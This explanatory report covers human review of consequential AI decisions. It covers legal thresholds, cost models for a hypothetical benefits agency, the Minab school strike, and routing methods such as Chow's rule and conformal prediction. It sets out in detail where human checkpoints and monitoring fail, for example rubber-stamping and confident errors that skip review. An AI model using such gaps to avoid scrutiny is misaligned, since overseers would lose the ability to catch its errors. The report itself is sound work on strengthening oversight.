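# Human Review of Consequential AI Decisions: Checkpoints, Remedies and Costs

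## What human review of an AI decision involves

Human review of an AI decision means that a person checks what an automated system has produced and can change it. Organisations use it where software helps decide benefit claims, job applications, loans, medical treatment and military targets. The check may happen before the output takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards, when someone complains or an auditor examines the case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. A process can easily provide one of these without the others, as when a clerk has an "approve" button but no case file to use in evaluating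 the decision.

### Consequential decisions

A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as the loss of a job, a benefit, medical treatment or liberty. Lawmakers define the threshold differently, and in UK law it depends on the decision's effect. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, gives examples in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Refusing a benefit or a visa, or issuing a fine, has a legal effect. Automatically refusing credit has a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation usually has neither. If an organisation cannot tell which people a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

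The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead lists the areas it covers: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential public services and benefits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A list is easier to apply than a test of seriousness, but it can leave out serious decisions. The Colorado law exempts fraud prevention, so it would probably not cover a bank's decision to freeze an account on suspicion of fraud, which the ICO gives as an example of a decision that can be significant. The list also omits policing and the use of force.

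The ICO uses "decision" to mean a conclusion that someone or something reaches by evaluating information about a person. A shop's payment terminal that rejects a type of card does not make a decision in this sense, because the shop's owner made it when choosing which cards to accept. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment treat "kill questions" the same way. A form that asks whether applicants have the legal right to work in the UK applies a fixed rule without evaluating them, even though it rejects anyone who ticks the wrong box.

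### Deciding, recommending, scoring and ranking

An AI system makes a decision if its output takes effect without a person's involvement. It makes a recommendation if it proposes an outcome that a person then adopts or rejects. Many systems instead produce a score ("high risk of fraud") or a ranking of candidates from best to worst. These can still determine the outcome, even though they don't propose one. Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, and its recruiters read down a ranked list until they have filled the posts. Most applicants are then rejected because of their rank, without anyone opening their files.

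The ICO found much the same in practice when its staff gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded, in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, that the tools were in practice making them. In one case study, a manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. So the same tool can support some decisions and make others. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common this is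 among employers in general, though firms that volunteer to talk to a regulator are presumably not the most careless.

In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation", a term it borrows. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

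Colorado's law applies whenever an AI output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the result, whether by scoring, ranking, recommending or narrowing the options. This test avoids the question of who really decides. The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise a file for a human reader, although a summary can also influence its reader through what it omits.

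### How common automated decisions are

Official counts are low, and they depend heavily on what organisations call their systems. In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making, according to the impact assessment for the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that a person is still involved in many of them. Its recruitment findings, from the same month, give reason to doubt that inference. They also cite a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

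A newer figure, from the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), looks higher but is not comparable because interviewers asked only businesses that use AI. Of these, 5% reported automated decision-making, as did 8% of the large ones. AI users made up 41% of businesses handling digitised data, so the 5% equals about 2% of all data-handling businesses, not counting any automation that runs without AI.

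Financial firms often use AI to automate decisions, but seldom fully. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found some automated decision-making in 55% of AI uses and full autonomy in 2%. In a 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the 2026 figures in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) and added that only about 100 firms had completed the questionnaire.

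Government inventories count tools rather than decisions. The UK's public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools in November 2025, including systems for detecting benefit fraud. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Many of those uses don't involve decisions about individuals.

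### One decision and its touch points

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses an AI system to look for overpayments. A claimant works part-time in a shop and reports her earnings each month. The system compares her reports with her employer's payroll data, and in March the two differ. The system proposes a finding that the agency overpaid her, she receives a letter saying she owes the money, and the agency starts deducting it from her next payments. At several stages in this process, called touch points, a person can see and change what the system has produced.

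The earliest checkpoint comes before the system handles any live case, when managers set the rules. They choose which data the system uses and how large a gap should count as suspicious. They can test it on old cases with known answers and adjust the rules. A change at this stage alters thousands of later findings, but nobody has yet seen the individual claimant's file, so the ICO does not count the people who design a system as taking part in its decisions.

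The next touch point is the checkpoint, which a decision must pass before it takes effect. A caseworker sees the proposed finding and either lets it stand or overrides it, by changing or rejecting it. Suppose the shop paid the claimant's February wages late, so that two months' pay arrived in March and her income appeared to double. A caseworker who opens the payslips will notice this, but one who reads only the system's one-line reason may well miss it. Whether her case reaches a caseworker depends on routing, the rule that sends some outputs to a reviewer and lets others through. The EDPS regards the period before an output takes effect as the critical one. For this claimant, it is the only time when someone can stop the letter from going out.

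While the system runs, other staff monitor how many findings it proposes each day across all cases and how often caseworkers override them. If a payroll company misdates the wages of 3,000 people, the daily count jumps and a supervisor can halt the letters. The ICO warns that such errors, including out-of-date data, can quickly affect large numbers of people. Monitoring is suited to repeated faults, since a single late payment by one shop will not show up in the totals.

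After the letter arrives, the claimant can appeal, which means asking for a review of a decision already made. She knows things that the file does not contain, such as her manager's apology for the late wages. But she will appeal only if she understands the letter and has the time and nerve to dispute it, and by then the deductions may have begun. Under Colorado's new law, an organisation must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. If the person asks, it must also tell them how to correct wrong data and offer a human reconsideration, though it has to offer the reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

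Months later, an auditor may re-examine a sample of closed cases using the original evidence. The audit can find wrong decisions that nobody appealed. It helps the people in those cases only if the agency then gives them a remedy, such as a refund. Otherwise, it benefits future claimants through better rules.

### Errors by the system and errors by the reviewer

A system can wrongly act against someone (a false positive), as it did with the shop worker. It can also fail to act when it should (a false negative), such as when it passes over a claimant whom the agency overpaid. In medicine, false negatives are often more serious. The EDPS notes that in 2018 England's health care regulator raised concerns about a Babylon Health symptom checker that had missed signs of serious conditions, including heart attacks.

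An agency can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it sets the system to flag smaller gaps in income, the system misses fewer overpayments but wrongly flags more people. Caseworkers at a checkpoint can catch only the wrong flags, because they see only the findings that the system proposes. Finding the missed overpayments requires an audit that also samples unflagged cases.

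Reviewers can also err in two ways. They can miss a wrong output, or they can wrongly change a correct one, which is a false overturn. A wrong output that takes effect, whether a reviewer missed it or nobody reviewed it, is an escaped error. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they correct. It means little without a measure of false overturns, because a caseworker who rejected every finding would have a catch rate of 100% but would also reject every correct finding. A caseworker who approved everything would make no false overturns but would correct no errors. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it, makes reviewers more likely to approve everything.

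### The agency in numbers

The agency and its figures are hypothetical. Each year its AI proposes 100,000 findings that a claimant was overpaid, and 4% of them are wrong. A wrong finding that stands costs the claimant £2,000. A review takes 20 minutes and costs £15. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong findings, a rate chosen for illustration rather than taken from the experiments that have measured it. They also overturn 1% of the correct findings, and each of these mistakes costs the agency £500 in overpayments it does not recover.

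If reviewers check every finding, the year turns out like this:

| | Finding is wrong (4,000) | Finding is correct (96,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overturns it | 2,400 errors caught | 960 false overturns |
| Reviewer lets it stand | 1,600 escaped errors | 95,040 correct findings stand |

Without review, the 4,000 wrong findings would cost claimants £8 million. Reviewing everything would save them 2,400 × £2,000 = £4.8 million. The reviews would cost £1.5 million and the false overturns 960 × £500 = £480,000, leaving a net gain of £2.82 million.

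The same sum for a single finding is

gain = (error rate × catch rate × cost of a wrong finding) − (share correct × false-overturn rate × cost of a false overturn) − cost of the review

or £48.00 − £4.80 − £15.00 = £28.20.

Reviewers wrongly overturn only 1% of correct findings, but 29% of their 3,360 overrides are mistakes because correct findings outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. About 1.7% of the findings that stand after review are wrong, compared with 4% before review. The work takes about 33,000 hours a year, or roughly 20 full-time jobs.

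The calculation leaves out appeals, which would correct some of the 4,000 wrong findings even without a checkpoint, so the checkpoint is worth less than £2.82 million. It also gives a pound lost by a claimant the same weight as a pound lost by the agency. Claimants keep the £4.8 million, while the agency bears the £1.98 million in staff time and uncollected debts, so the checkpoint appears in the agency's own budget only as a cost.

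## Why high-stakes decisions are given a human checkpoint

The benefits agency's reviewers catch enough wrong findings to cover the cost of the checkpoint. Most defenders of human checkpoints give reasons other than savings. They say that a person may know something the system doesn't, that some harm is permanent, that software repeats its mistakes, that someone must answer for a decision, or that people deserve a hearing. Each argument has a premise that critics can dispute, and some of the arguments support other safeguards better than they support having a reviewer approve each case.

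### Facts the system never had

An AI system can use only the data it receives. The person affected, or an official who looks into the case, may know a fact that is missing from the data and would change the result. A person should therefore check the decision before it takes effect.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) retells how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check using data from the web flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one person took the trouble to investigate.

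The argument for a human checkpoint assumes that the reviewer will know the fact the system is missing. This assumption is weak, because a caseworker who reads the same file as the system has nothing to add. Before a benefits agency issues a finding about a shop worker, asking her about her wages may do more good than having a second person read her file.

Huq thinks that stories like Taylor's mislead, because reviewers who can correct wrong decisions can also overturn correct ones. He cites two studies in which officers overrode statistical estimates of whether an offender would reoffend, and made the estimates less accurate overall. The benefits agency's reviewers remove 2,400 errors and add 960. If they overturned 2.5% of correct findings instead of 1%, they would add 2,400, and the agency would make as many mistakes as it did without reviewers, though the added mistakes would be less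 serious than the ones removed.

The studies concern forecasts, where the alternative to an officer's judgement is statistics from many past cases. Checking whether an employer paid someone late is a different task, so the results don't transfer directly to the benefits agency.

Huq also argues that extra facts are often irrelevant. If the speed limit is 50 miles per hour, a driver's good reasons for going faster don't count, though they might under a rule to "drive reasonably". This is a fair reply to people who want an exception to a fixed rule, but it doesn't address Taylor's case, where the problem was a false entry about something that did count.

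His stronger objection is that an agency should repair bad data for everyone, because correcting individual cases can keep a faulty system in use. But repairs take time, and some facts are too unusual for any database to include. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for both system-wide rules and an individual right to contest decisions.

### Harm that an appeal cannot undo

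An appeal protects people only if winning it puts them back roughly where they were. That is possible when an agency has wrongly taken someone's money, but not when someone has died. Where no later remedy would work, a person has to review the decision before it takes effect.

This is the best argument for checking beforehand, and Huq accepts a version of it. He suggests there may be a duty to keep a human role in lethal drone strikes if doing so leads to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort. But the argument only establishes when the check should happen, not that a person can do it well.

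### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

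In the war on Iran, US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a route and weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

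Most information about the error comes from anonymous sources. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Maven then included the site among its recommended targets. By their account, some US Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

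Other sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Evidence was readily available in satellite images, which showed separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

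Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. If so, the target passed a human checkpoint. But anyone checking the target against the old records would probably have seen nothing wrong, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out. Reviewers could have caught the mistake by comparing old satellite photographs with current ones, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this.

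Speed probably made this less likely. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg's sources. Steven Feldstein, a former US diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Maven removed the delay that Huq thought might make a human role worth keeping.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more broadly that when a model draws on thousands of data points, no person can sift through them all to tell whether its output is wrong. That may be true of many targets, but at Minab a reviewer needed to know only that the building was a school.

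Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

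The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. A preliminary assessment had already put the US at fault by March, an official told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026). The findings of a formal investigation reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by the television station KEYT said the report had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and required further inquiry. Bloomberg's sources instead said in October that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

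Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He said that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error. A check after a strike cannot help those who have died, but it could correct the records before the next strike.

### One flaw, thousands of cases

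Software applies the same rule to everyone, so one flaw can harm every person whose data trigger it. The usual examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which governments wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people. Officials make mistakes too, but different officials make different ones, which limits how many people any single mistake affects. This is an argument for having people check the software's decisions before they affect the public.

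Variation between officials can itself be an injustice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow national sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. One study he cites found that differences between judges then doubled, and that a defendant could get six months longer by being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Human errors do not always vary, however, since officials who share a prejudice tend to make the same mistakes.

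Unlike scattered human errors, a repeated flaw can be fixed once for everyone, provided that someone notices it. A caseworker who sees one file at a time may miss it, but staff who monitor the totals will probably notice. Repeated flaws are therefore a stronger reason for testing before launch and monitoring afterwards than for having a person approve each case, though a run of similar overrides by caseworkers can also alert the monitoring staff.

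### Someone to answer for the decision

A person harmed by a decision is entitled to have someone explain it, accept blame if it was wrong and face the consequences. Software cannot do these things, which is an argument for having a named person approve each serious decision.

But a person can approve something without controlling it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares someone in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and run it.

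Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank and wrongly concluded there was too much. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

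Early newspaper reports blamed the reactor accident on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made it worse, but others had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish sees the same risk of misplaced blame for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, who faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing. These accidents show that adding a human approver can hide where control lies, though a few well-known cases can't establish how often the wrong person is blamed.

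The public statements about Minab carry the same risk. Cooper, Amodei and the retired general David Petraeus have all stressed the human role in the final decision. But the reported causes include a neglected database, ignored warnings and cuts to the civilian-harm team, and a reviewer approving a single target could not have fixed any of these. Having a human approver has not led to a public account of who was responsible either. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the US administration had still not directly accepted blame.

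A signature is meaningful only if the person signing has the time and information to refuse. The managers who choose the data and set the pace must also answer for those choices. At the benefits agency, they would include whoever decided that a caseworker should handle each finding in 20 minutes.

### A hearing from someone who understands

When a government takes something important from a person, it owes her a chance to present her reasons to someone who can understand them. Defenders of a right to a hearing add that software cannot understand reasons in the sense that matters, so a human must take part in the decision.

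Huq doubts that human decisions are always more dignified. A benefits claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or dislikes her, and she might find a machine less humiliating. He also notes that officials make many decisions without giving reasons, and that a defendant can find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human failings don't justify letting machines decide, because comparing the two overlooks the special moral and emotional considerations involved in judging people. Their disagreement with Huq is narrow, because he also excludes machines from decisions with an ethical component. He has in mind predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. But even then, someone has to make the ethical decision of how much risk justifies keeping a person in jail.

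Newer software has weakened one premise of the argument. Huq wrote about tools that sort people using a fixed set of data and so could not consider a claimant's own explanation. A system planned in Nevada would read the transcripts of unemployment benefit hearings and draft a ruling for a human referee to sign. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW (2025), an Australian public law blog. If the referee disagreed with the draft and revised it, the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

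A claimant there could give her reasons in full, and the software would take them into account, but whether anyone had heard her would depend on what the referee did in those five minutes. The investigation might improve the tool, but referees could also learn from it that signing is less trouble than disagreeing.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the EU's version of the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to focus less on protecting human decisions and more on strengthening human agency. For a claimant, that could mean being able to understand a decision and challenge it effectively. An appeal after the decision can also provide this, so the right to a hearing does not by itself require a human check beforehand.

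### What people regard as fair

In a 2024 government survey cited by the ICO, 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. Participants in ICO-commissioned research on hiring had similar worries and a limited understanding of how automated decisions work. They also wanted to know when employers use such systems and how the systems reach decisions. These findings don't show whether a human reviewer would relieve people's concerns or whether a good appeal would do as well.

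*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and lists human oversight, transparency and the ability to contest a decision among the things that make a process seem fair. It doesn't separate the effect of having a human reviewer from the effect of being able to contest the decision. It also describes an experiment that compared five ways of explaining a decision. Whether the outcome was favourable affected people's sense of fairness more than the style of explanation did. People may therefore feel that an unfavourable decision is unfair no matter how good the process was.

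Work associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links being heard by an official to greater willingness to obey the law afterwards. That would favour a hearing with a person, though Huq notes that later researchers have challenged the evidence. But people may eventually come to demand AI decisions from government, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

Following public preference can make decisions worse. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, partly because of pressure from residents. Huq reports that the city found far fewer defective pipes once people made the choices instead. A human reviewer might reassure people without correcting many errors, so surveys of trust cannot replace measurements of accuracy.

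### When to check beforehand

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that has sound data and meets the usual performance standards. This is a sensible demand for any system, but even a well-calibrated one makes mistakes. Whether a person should look for them before a decision takes effect depends mainly on what harm a mistake would do and whether the reviewer could recognise it.

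A human check before a decision takes effect is easiest to justify when the harm would be permanent or severe and the system probably lacks a fact that a person could supply. Both conditions held at Minab, where the check also needed current information from a source independent of the target list. Taylor's case was less extreme because an agency can reverse a refusal of housing assistance. But she could have spent months without a home in the meantime, and a phone call might have exposed the false entry.

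Appeals can often deal with smaller losses that an organisation can fully repair. If the benefits agency wrongly deducts £40 from a claimant with savings, it can pay her back. But the same deduction could leave another claimant unable to pay her rent, and a refund would not undo an eviction. The agency can avoid much of this harm by delaying deductions until the appeal period ends. That would make the decision easier to reverse without requiring a caseworker to read every file.

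Delay can also cause harm. If a bank's system detects what looks like theft from a customer's account, the money may be gone before a reviewer opens the case. It makes sense to freeze the account at once and have a person review the freeze within hours, before the customer misses a rent payment.

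## Choosing which decisions a person sees

The benefits agency gains overall from reviewing all 100,000 findings, but not from every review. Many findings are almost certainly right, and checking them takes staff time and occasionally leads a reviewer to overturn one by mistake. A routing rule is meant to send reviewers only the findings where a check is worth more than it costs.

### When a review pays

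The earlier formula for the gain from a single finding also shows which findings to review. Let p be the chance that the finding is wrong, s the catch rate, L the harm of an escaped error, c the cost of a review, f the false-overturn rate and M the cost of a false overturn. A review pays when

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M

Collecting the terms in p on the left and dividing gives the threshold:

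p > (c + f × M) / (s × L + f × M)

For the agency this is (£15 + £5) / (£1,200 + £5), or about 1.66%, so a finding is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is more than about 1 in 60.

The threshold is low because a wrong finding costs a claimant 133 times as much as a review costs the agency. It would double to 3.3% if caseworkers caught only 30% of the errors in the cases they reviewed, so an agency with weak reviewers should send them fewer cases.

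On average, 4% of the agency's findings are wrong, so reviewing all of them is worthwhile. But suppose the system can rank findings by risk, and the riskiest 20,000 contain 70% of the errors. Then 14% of those 20,000 are wrong. The error rate among the other 80,000 is 1.5%, just under the threshold.

| | Review all 100,000 | Review the riskiest 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 2,400 | 1,680 |
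| Escaped errors | 1,600 | 2,320 |
| False overturns | 960 | 172 |
| Cost of reviews | £1.5 million | £300,000 |
| Net gain | £2.82 million | £2.97 million |

Reviewing a fifth of the findings produces a slightly larger net gain than reviewing all of them, but claimants do worse. The agency saves £1.59 million in staff time and debts that would otherwise go uncollected, while another 720 people pay money they don't owe, £1.44 million in all. Reviewing everything would be better if a wrong finding did just over £2,200 of harm instead of £2,000.

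The agency can also drop a doubtful finding without reviewing it, which costs £500 if the finding was correct. Dropping it becomes cheaper than a review once the chance of error passes about 37%, because reviewers let 40% of wrong findings through. A review is the cheapest choice when the chance of error is between 1.66% and about 37%.

### Sending reviewers the uncertain cases

Engineers working on character recognition faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when a machine had to either read a smudged letter or pass it to a clerk. The solution, Chow's rule, gives the system a "reject option". The system works out the probability of each possible answer and picks the likeliest. It declines to answer if that probability is below

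1 − (cost of declining / cost of an error)

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) traces later research on selective classification to this rule. The rule assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate, that all kinds of error are equally serious, and that declining to decide carries a fixed penalty.

At the agency, declining costs £15 and an error costs £2,000, so Chow's rule would send a finding to review if its chance of error exceeded 0.75%. That is less than half the threshold worked out above, because the £15 does not include the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. If the 80,000 safer findings all had a risk close to their 1.5% average, the agency would review them too under this rule and lose £154,000.

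Learning to defer replaces the fixed price with a model of the reviewer. Developers train two components together: a predictor, which answers the case, and a rejector, which decides whether to hand it over. The rejector hands over a case when

expected cost of the reviewer's errors + cost of the review < expected cost of the system's errors

Training software can't easily minimise a count of mistakes because the count changes in jumps, so developers have it minimise a smoother quantity, called a surrogate loss, which accounts for the expert's accuracy and the cost of review.

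Chow's rule treats two findings alike if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, even if caseworkers are much more likely to catch the error in one of them. Suppose the likely error in the first is a late wage payment, which caseworkers spot 90% of the time. Reviewing that finding gains about £70. In the second, the likely error is a mix-up between two employees with similar names, which caseworkers spot only 10% of the time because the file looks normal, so reviewing it loses about £10.

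The method needs records of how reviewers decided many past cases and of the right answer in each. An agency that has never re-examined its closed files doesn't have those answers. The method also assumes that reviewers stay much the same, so a rejector trained on last year's reviewers may misjudge this year's.

### Conformal prediction with abstention

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about errors that doesn't depend on the model being accurate. The system produces a set of the answers it can't rule out, and a person decides the case if that set doesn't settle it. The version that Singh and colleagues study works like this:

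1. Take past cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong or unsure.
3. Choose an error allowance, such as 10%, and find the cutoff that 90% of the scores fall at or below. With 999 cases, a small correction for sample size makes this the 900th smallest score.
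4. In a new case, score each possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the cutoff. If exactly one answer remains, it takes effect. If several remain, or none, a person decides.

The set will then contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on average. The guarantee requires only that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, a condition called exchangeability.

Coverage can average 90% even when no rare cases are covered. Since 96% of the agency's findings are correct, covering 93.75% of the correct findings and none of the wrong ones would be enough to reach 90%. In tests on 15 datasets, which included card fraud, loan defaults and truck breakdowns, Singh and colleagues found that coverage of the rare outcome sometimes fell below 1%.

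Mondrian conformal prediction fixes this by calculating a separate cutoff for each answer. It raised coverage of the rare outcome by an average of 61.7 percentage points. With a 10% allowance, on average no more than 400 of the agency's 4,000 wrong findings would pass as correct without review. Neither Chow's rule nor learning to defer provides such a limit.

However, the guarantee doesn't limit the number of reviews. A weak model will fail to rule out either answer in most cases, and nearly all of them will go to a person. Singh and colleagues therefore calculate a break-even price for review by dividing the avoided error costs by the share of cases that go to a person. They report that handing unclear cases to a person lowers total costs under realistic review budgets.

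Their break-even formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, although they also model reviewers who do. For the agency's riskiest 20,000 findings, the break-even price would be £280 per review with perfect reviewers, but about £164 with its actual reviewers.

### Triggers based on stakes

A stakes trigger sends a case to a person because an error would do serious harm, however confident the system is. The routing formula supports this. Solved for harm instead of probability, it becomes

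L > (c + (1 − p) × f × M) / (p × s)

A finding with only a 0.5% chance of being wrong is still worth reviewing if a mistake would cause more than about £6,700 of harm. An eviction could easily cost a claimant that much.

In a Utah pilot with the company Legion Health, an AI renews existing prescriptions but can't start new treatments or change doses. Signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy send the case straight to a licensed clinician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

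The stakes can vary within a single page of a financial document. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, notes that misreading a letter in a paragraph matters much less than reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes separate error limits for critical items such as amounts and account numbers, because good average accuracy can hide failures on them. The proposal is theoretical and includes no test results.

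These triggers work only if someone foresaw the harm and the system has the information to recognise it. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the trigger will not fire. Legion's patients can ask for a human review at any time, but this helps only those who suspect that something is wrong.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

A rule that sends only uncertain decisions to a person misses the errors a system makes with confidence. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) gives a sense of how often this can happen. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. He tested eight setups with different instructions or output formats and compared the labels with those of human coders.

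One could treat disagreement between the setups as a sign of doubt and send a person only the disputed questions, about 24% of the total. The reviewer would then miss roughly half of the main setup's apparent errors, because on 191 questions all eight setups agreed on a label that differed from the human one.

Some of the 191 may be defensible readings of an ambiguous question, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the eight setups use the same model and therefore make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

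A confidence score can also measure the wrong thing. Yorke flagged any output scoring below 0.99 in all eight setups. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of outputs flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The score was the model's probability for one fragment of its output, and when the model wrote out its reasoning first, that fragment could come before the final answer.

A score is well calibrated if, among all findings given a 2% chance of error, about 2% turn out to be wrong. Suppose the agency's system reports only half the true risk. Findings that are wrong 3% of the time then get a score of 1.5% and fall below the 1.66% threshold. The agency could instead review the 20,000 findings with the highest scores, since halving every score leaves the order unchanged. But it could not then tell from the scores whether 20,000 was the right number.

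Scores can also become less reliable as conditions change. If a payroll company changes how it dates wages, the error rate among the 80,000 "safe" findings could rise from 1.5% to 4% without any change in their scores. Uncaught errors in that group would rise from 1,200 to 3,200 a year, and caseworkers wouldn't notice because they never open those files.

The software changes too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two releases of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older release gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. This was an improvement, but a cutoff set for the old release would select different scans under the new one.

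### Random samples

The agency can discover these failures only by checking some findings that its routing rule would let through. If it picks them at random, every unreviewed finding has the same chance of selection, and the share of errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the whole group. A sample of n findings from a group with error rate q will contain at least one error with probability

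1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The method assumes nothing about the AI system, but it does assume that whoever checks the sample can recognise an error.

Suppose the agency samples 1,000 of the 80,000 findings, at a cost of £15,000. It should expect 15 errors if the rate is still 1.5%, and 40 if it has drifted to 4%. A change that large will be obvious. Smaller differences are much harder to detect, because 15 errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.8% and 2.5%. The agency therefore can't tell from the sample whether the group's error rate is just above or below the 1.66% threshold.

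Ordinary reviewers would also miscount the errors. They would catch about 9 of the 15 errors and wrongly overturn about 10 correct findings. Their 19 overrides would look like a reasonable estimate of the number of errors, although more than half would be mistakes. A sample meant to measure errors needs a slower, more thorough check than a routine review.

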